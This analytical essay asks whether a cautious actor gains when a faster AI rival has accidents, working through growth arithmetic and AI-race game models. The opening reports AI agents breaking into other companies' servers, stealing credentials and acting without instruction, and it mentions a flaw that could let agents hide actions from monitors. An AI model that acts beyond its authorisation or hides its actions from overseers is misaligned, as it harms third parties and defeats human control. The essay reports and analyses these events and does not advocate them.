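Hugging Face had launched no agents and still had to deal with an intrusion across dozens of servers, the theft of some credentials, and a public disclosure. Nobody has published what this cost. OpenAI's agents had also broken into software that a customer was running at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and used it as a base for later attacks. The agents' speed harmed these companies without benefiting them, and they had no say in it.

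The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified had to find out whether the agents had harmed them. The US Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the federal bodies involved. Condon reports that OpenAI's agents had found access keys for government data and that other agents had reposted public information without being told to. Both agencies said they had found no harm. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Even when an attempt fails, dealing with it takes time, as it did for the maintainer who rejected the malicious code in the UK exercise.

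OpenAI's repairs did help outsiders somewhat. In September, OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in a widely used data-compression tool while attacking the company's defences, and the tool's maintainers have since released corrected versions. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

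The political response reached every laboratory. Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, US lawmakers worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release. A careful laboratory would face the same vetting as OpenAI. This resembles the way one airline's accident makes passengers afraid of other airlines, except that here the fear spreads through officials.

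New rules could still help a slower actor if they reduced the fast actors' advantage. Amodei wants a federal law that would make companies assess risks before each new training run, submit their models to outside testing, and give independent assessors the same access as employees. None of these measures would require a person to approve an agent's actions, so a laboratory that already did this would get no credit for it. But the measures would slow its faster rivals more, because a laboratory that trains new models more often has more assessments to make.

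OpenAI's own proposal goes further in that direction. It would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass successive levels of capability. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from losing out to bolder ones. This proposal is the closest the year's accidents came to helping a slower actor, and it was still only a proposal in early December. In September, the day after OpenAI announced its second pause, Donald Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

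## Doing the sum: how often must the rival fail?

How often a rival must fail before waiting is the better choice depends on whether the competition ever ends, so ongoing and one-time competitions need different calculations. Shops that sell the same goods year after year can win back lost customers, but a laboratory that loses the race to an invention usually cannot recover, because whoever gets there first takes nearly everything.

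### Shops that compete year after year

Suppose the automatic shop and the clerks' shop start with equal sales. The automatic shop's *position* is its sales divided by the clerks' sales, so it starts at 1. Speed raises the position by 10% a year, and each accident cuts it by 30%.

Three years of 10% growth don't quite make up for one accident. The automatic shop's position rises to 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.331, but the accident takes 30% off that larger number and leaves the shop at 0.93, slightly behind the clerks. It has to grow by 43% to undo a 30% loss.

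Because these gains and losses multiply, it is easier to use their logarithms, which add:

*yearly change in log position = ln 1.10 + (accidents per year × ln 0.70) = 0.0953 − (accidents per year × 0.3567)*

The change is zero at 0.0953 ÷ 0.3567 = 0.27 accidents a year, or about one every 3.7 years. If the automatic shop has accidents more often than that, the clerks gain on it by waiting. The table gives the break-even gap between accidents, in years, for other assumptions.

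| | Speed adds 5% a year | Speed adds 10% a year | Speed adds 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident costs 10% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Accident costs 30% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Accident costs 60% | 19 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| Accident costs 90% | 47 | 24 | 13 |

A rival that gains 20% a year and loses 10% in each accident would need to have an accident about every seven months for its losses to cancel its gains. Few customers would stay with a rival that had accidents that often.

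The clerks need more accidents to break even if each one also hurts their own sales. If frightened customers cut those sales by 15%, the automatic shop's position falls to 0.70 ÷ 0.85 = 0.82 of its former level, a loss of only 18%. The break-even rate rises to 0.0953 ÷ 0.194 = 0.49 accidents a year, or about one every two years. If the clerks lose 30% as well, the position does not change, and no number of accidents will help them. If instead some of the automatic shop's customers switch to the clerks and the clerks' sales grow by 10%, one accident every 4.7 years is enough to break even.

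The clerks have accidents too. If they lose 30% of their sales once every ten years, the automatic shop's break-even rate rises from 0.27 to 0.37 accidents a year, or one every 2.7 years, because only the difference between the two accident rates matters here.

This calculation assumes that the 30% stays lost and that the speed edge compounds, and both assumptions need checking against the actual rival. Knight's electronic trading for clients returned to its earlier volume within two months. If customers return like that, the rival loses some income in an accident but keeps its position. If speed instead makes the automatic shop 25% bigger just once, a single lasting loss of 30% puts it at 0.875, permanently behind the clerks.

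A rival that learns from its accidents is much harder to beat. Suppose the automatic shop has its first accident after three years and fixes the fault, so that the second comes six years later and the third twelve years after that. The first accident puts the clerks ahead for about nine months. They never lead again, because by the second accident the automatic shop has grown so much that it is still 16% larger than theirs afterwards.

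### The average rival and the typical rival

The average can mislead here because a few firms with unusually few accidents grow very large and pull it up. Suppose there is a 29% chance of an accident each year. The average position over many such rivals then grows by 0.4% a year, because 1.10 × (1 − 0.29 × 0.30) = 1.004. But the typical rival, which has the usual share of accidents, shrinks by 0.8% a year. After 50 years, the average is 1.24 times the starting position, while the typical rival is at 0.67 times.

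John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler who bets repeatedly should maximise the growth rate of his money, not its average. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. A gambler who stakes everything each time has the highest average, which rises by 20% a round, but his chance of having any money after ten rounds is 0.6%. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (2008) notes more generally that such an investor inevitably goes bankrupt. Kelly's gambler would stake a fifth of his money each time, and it would grow by about 2% a round.

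Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that Kelly's gambler will almost surely outperform any essentially different strategy in the long run, according to *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019). This is the best mathematical support for the hopeful view, since a fast actor that stakes everything on its speed will eventually lose to a more careful one. But the theorem does not favour slow actors as such, because Kelly's gambler still bets at every opportunity, but with smaller stakes. He is more like Virtu, with its automatic freeze, than like a clerk who checks every refund.

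The typical rival is the right one to study if there is only one. With many rivals the average matters more, because their combined sales follow it. The difference is small for 30% accidents, where the break-even gap between accidents shortens only from 3.7 years to 3.3, but large for 90% accidents. A single rival loses ground if it has a 90% accident every 24 years, while an industry of such rivals keeps gaining unless each firm has one about every ten years.

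A rival that has accidents often enough to lose in the long run can still be ahead after ten years. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* explains that the growth rate converges to its expected value with probability one over time, but raises the objection that the time available in economic problems is often not very long. Suppose the rival has an accident every three years on average, which is often enough for the clerks to win eventually. Over ten years it should have three or four accidents, but there is about a 35% chance that it has two or fewer and stays ahead. For the clerks to be 90% sure of being ahead after ten years, the rival would need to have an accident every 1.9 years on average, twice the break-even rate.

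The clerks don't know the rate, either. If they have watched their rival for four years and seen one accident, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 1.4 accidents a year. The break-even rate of 0.27 is well inside that interval, so they can't tell from this record whether their strategy will ruin them or make them rich. They would learn more from the rival's near misses, if they could find out about them.

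### When one accident is fatal

If an accident destroys the rival, its position is multiplied by zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no growth rate can make up for the loss, and a rival that runs any steady risk of such an accident will eventually fail. The clerks only need to stay in business until then.

Suppose they will have to close once the automatic shop is three times their size. At 10% a year this takes eleven and a half years. If the automatic shop has a 5% chance of a fatal accident each year, the chance of one happening before they close is about 45%. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be nearly 6%.

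With three such rivals and independent faults, the chance that all three fail in time is only 9%. If all three run the same software, one fault might destroy them together, which would raise the chance towards 45%. So the clerks should prefer rivals that all use the same system, provided that its failure does not bring down the clerks too.

### A race for one prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) has the closest model of a contest that ends when somebody wins. Teams compete to be first to build a powerful AI system, and each can take safety precautions or skip them. A safe team moves at speed 1 and an unsafe team at speed *s* > 1. An unsafe team risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability of this is *p* if the team never takes precautions. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it.

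The model also includes a small cost of being safe, small rewards along the way, and a chance that someone catches an unsafe team. These hardly matter when the prize is large and close, so they can be left out at first.

Say the prize is $300 million, a safe team needs 30 months, and *s* is 1.5, so an unsafe team needs 20 months. Han and colleagues measure what a team earns per unit of time, which rewards finishing early. The table gives the expected monthly earnings of the team in the left-hand column.

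| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | $5 million | nothing |
| Unsafe team | $15 million × (1 − *p*) | $7.5 million × (1 − *p*) |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if $5 million is more than $7.5 million × (1 − *p*), which means *p* above one third. In general:

*1/2 > (1 − p) × s/2, so p > 1 − 1/s*

That condition says what would be best for both teams, but it doesn't say what they will do. For that, Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better. Imagine a large population in which half the teams are safe and half unsafe, so that a team is equally likely to meet either. Safety spreads if a safe team's two possible results add up to more than an unsafe team's:

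*1/2 + 0 > (1 − p) × (s + s/2), so p > 1 − 1/(3s)*

With the numbers in the table, $5 million has to exceed $22.5 million × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* above 0.78. Both results match the paper's, which are 0.33 and 0.78 for *s* = 1.5. If we put the smaller costs and rewards back in, at the values the paper uses for its main example of a short race, the 0.33 stays the same and the 0.78 becomes 0.77.

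Between the two thresholds, all the teams would be better off if everyone were safe, but they copy one another into being unsafe. In the paper's simulations with *s* = 1.5, unsafe play took over at a disaster probability of 0.6, and safe play prevailed at 0.9. Han and colleagues argue that when the probability is below 0.33, regulation forcing teams to be safe would do harm, because everyone gains from getting the technology sooner. That conclusion holds only if a disaster harms just the team that causes it, as the model assumes.

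Neither threshold means that a slower actor gains by waiting. A safe team that meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize, even if the unsafe team has a disaster. Above 0.78, safe teams do well because they often meet other safe teams and share prizes with them. A safe team facing an unsafe rival would earn more by becoming unsafe itself at any *p* below 1, because even a small chance of half the prize is better than nothing.

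This also explains an otherwise strange result in a supplement by Han and colleagues. When they let the disaster take away part or all of the safe team's earnings as well, the thresholds for a short race did not change, because the safe team had earned too little for the loss to matter.

Adding competitors raises the *p* needed for safety to spread. With five teams instead of two, it has to exceed 0.94, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the race. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on networks in which a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became less common for nearly all values of speed and risk. When every team had the same number of competitors, the network made almost no difference.

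When the prize is far away, the model behaves more like the two shops, because the teams live on their smaller earnings in the meantime. With the paper's values, and no chance that anyone catches an unsafe team, a team that is always safe prevails over unsafe ones if *p* is above 0.64. A team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move prevails if *p* is above only 0.25. Copying works well because it punishes the unsafe rival and denies it the extra share of the market. But a slower actor that copies its rival must give up its human check whenever the rival has none.

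### When the disaster hits everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an older model, assumes that no team can profit from the winner's failure. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, every team gets zero, including the careful ones.

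A losing team still gets something if the winner succeeds, depending on how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A losing team's expected payoff is therefore:

*(1 − enmity) × the winner's safety*

With an enmity of 0.5, a rival that cuts its safety from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the loser's payoff from 0.45 to 0.30. A rival's recklessness never helps anyone in this model, though with an enmity of 1 it makes no difference to the loser.

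If the teams know each other's skill, one can calculate the leader's safety. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team in skill. To win, that team would have to set its safety 0.3 below the leader's, and its chance of getting the prize would equal that lower safety. With an enmity of 1, it gets nothing from losing, so it will try this whenever its safety would still be above zero. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster for everybody. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

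With full enmity and skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the figures are 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous, but a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than a team that knows nothing. This is a problem for a slower actor, who needs to know as much as possible about its rival to do any of these sums.

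Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the disaster in this model could be an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, rather than the end of the world, because the payoffs would be the same. Such a ban is what a slower actor in the same business has to fear from a rival's accident. They also study a way to make the race safer, in which every team pledges to donate part of the prize to good causes. If the teams pledge half, and value the donations as highly as winning the money themselves, the leader in the example can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

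In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. Above a certain market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. So a slower actor can be right that its rival's accidents outweigh the gains from speed, and the rival may still not slow down.

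### What the slower actor inherits

In the model by Han and colleagues, a safe team inherits nothing when its rival fails, and in the Armstrong model there is nothing to inherit. Real cases fall somewhere between inheriting nothing and inheriting everything. The following extension of the Han model, which is not in their paper, shows how much the inheritance matters.

Let *h* be the share of the prize that passes to the safe team if its unsafe rival has a disaster, minus any harm the disaster does to the safe team. If all the rival's customers come over and the disaster does the safe team no harm, *h* is 1. If half of them go elsewhere, or if they all come over but the clean-up costs the safe team half of what it gains, *h* is 0.5.

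A safe team facing an unsafe rival now gets the share *h* with probability *p*, at the end of its own slower race. If it became unsafe instead, it would split the prize with its rival, get there sooner by a factor of *s*, and run the same risk of disaster. Staying safe pays if:

*p × h > (1 − p) × s/2, so p > s ÷ (s + 2h)*

| Share inherited (*h*) | *s* = 1.1 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
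| 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0 | never | never | never |

These are probabilities for the whole race. If the unsafe team's race lasts 20 months, a *p* of 0.43 amounts to about 29% a year, and 0.60 to about 42%. The disaster also has to make the rival lose the entire prize. The attack on Hugging Face would not count, since OpenAI released its next model within weeks.

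The formula assumes that an unsafe team inherits nothing when another unsafe team fails. This favours the safe team by making caution a condition for inheriting, which it was not when Waymo took over from Cruise. Suppose instead that an unsafe team can also inherit a share *h* of its failed rival's half, and that the two teams' disasters are independent. At *s* = 1.5, the threshold then rises from 0.43 to 0.54 if *h* = 1, and from 0.60 to 0.67 if *h* = 0.5.

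In the cases for which there is evidence, *h* was small for anyone with a human check. The firms that bought Knight traded as fast as it had, and no laboratory where people approve every action was there to take OpenAI's customers. At *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1.5, a slower actor should wait only if it thinks its rival has at least an 88% chance of losing everything. If the spillover is larger than the inheritance, *h* is negative, and the slower actor does best if its rival has no disaster.

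An actor can influence *h* but not the rival's accident rate. It can raise *h* by maintaining spare capacity and keeping its own systems separate from the rival's. When *s* is 1.5, raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the required probability from 0.79 to 0.60.

### What people did when they raced

All of these models assume that players either calculate their best move or copy successful players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead recruited people online and paired them to run competing companies in a technology race. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

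In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately. An unsafe player facing a safe rival earned 2.4 points, and the rival earned 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 points each, and two safe players earned 1 each. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after every round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

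A winner who had always been unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all his earnings. The risk was half as large if he had been unsafe half the time, and losers did not face it.

Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. They chose the unsafe option 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. In a group that the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose it 64.0% of the time. The difference between that group and the others is statistically significant, but small given how much lower the risk was. The second prediction, that players who had taken bigger gambles in an earlier task would be more likely to choose the unsafe option, also failed.

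The researchers also looked for other patterns in the data, and the rival's last move mattered most. In their fullest analysis, players who had chosen the safe option in the last round had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to the unsafe one if their rival had chosen the unsafe option in that round.

Players who had fallen behind also chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This is the more worrying result for a slower actor, which by definition falls behind. Waiting for the rival's accident means keeping the human check while behind, when people are most tempted to drop it. A fast rival that has just lost ground in an accident may also respond by taking more risks. The Patriot's commanders did not, but a firm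 with impatient shareholders might.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice, and 0.113 when it doesn't. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they had not planned the analysis before they saw the data. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the pattern if anything reversed, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. The stakes were also tiny, and no third party could get hurt.

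Under the experiment's rules, waiting for the rival to fail could not help, because a loser got nothing extra when the winner had a setback (*h* was zero, in the terms used above). A player who was always safe against an always unsafe rival could expect 5.4 points over the average nine rounds, whatever the risk. By being unsafe as well, the player could expect 68 × (1 − *p*), which is still 6.8 points at a 90% risk. Always being safe against such a rival is better only if the risk is above 92%.

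At 90%, a better strategy than either was to play safe in the first round and copy the rival afterwards. Against an unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind for the whole race. His success has little to do with caution. He collects the higher payments for being unsafe, and because he always comes second, he never faces the setback. Over nine rounds he can expect 16.6 points, more than twice as much as the players who try to win.

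The result would be quite different if the 100 points passed to the loser whenever the winner had a setback. A player who was always safe against an always unsafe rival would then expect 5.4 + 100 × *p* points, and being safe would be the better strategy if the risk was above about 37%. Two of the experiment's three groups faced a higher maximum risk than that. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would be patient enough to wait for the prize.
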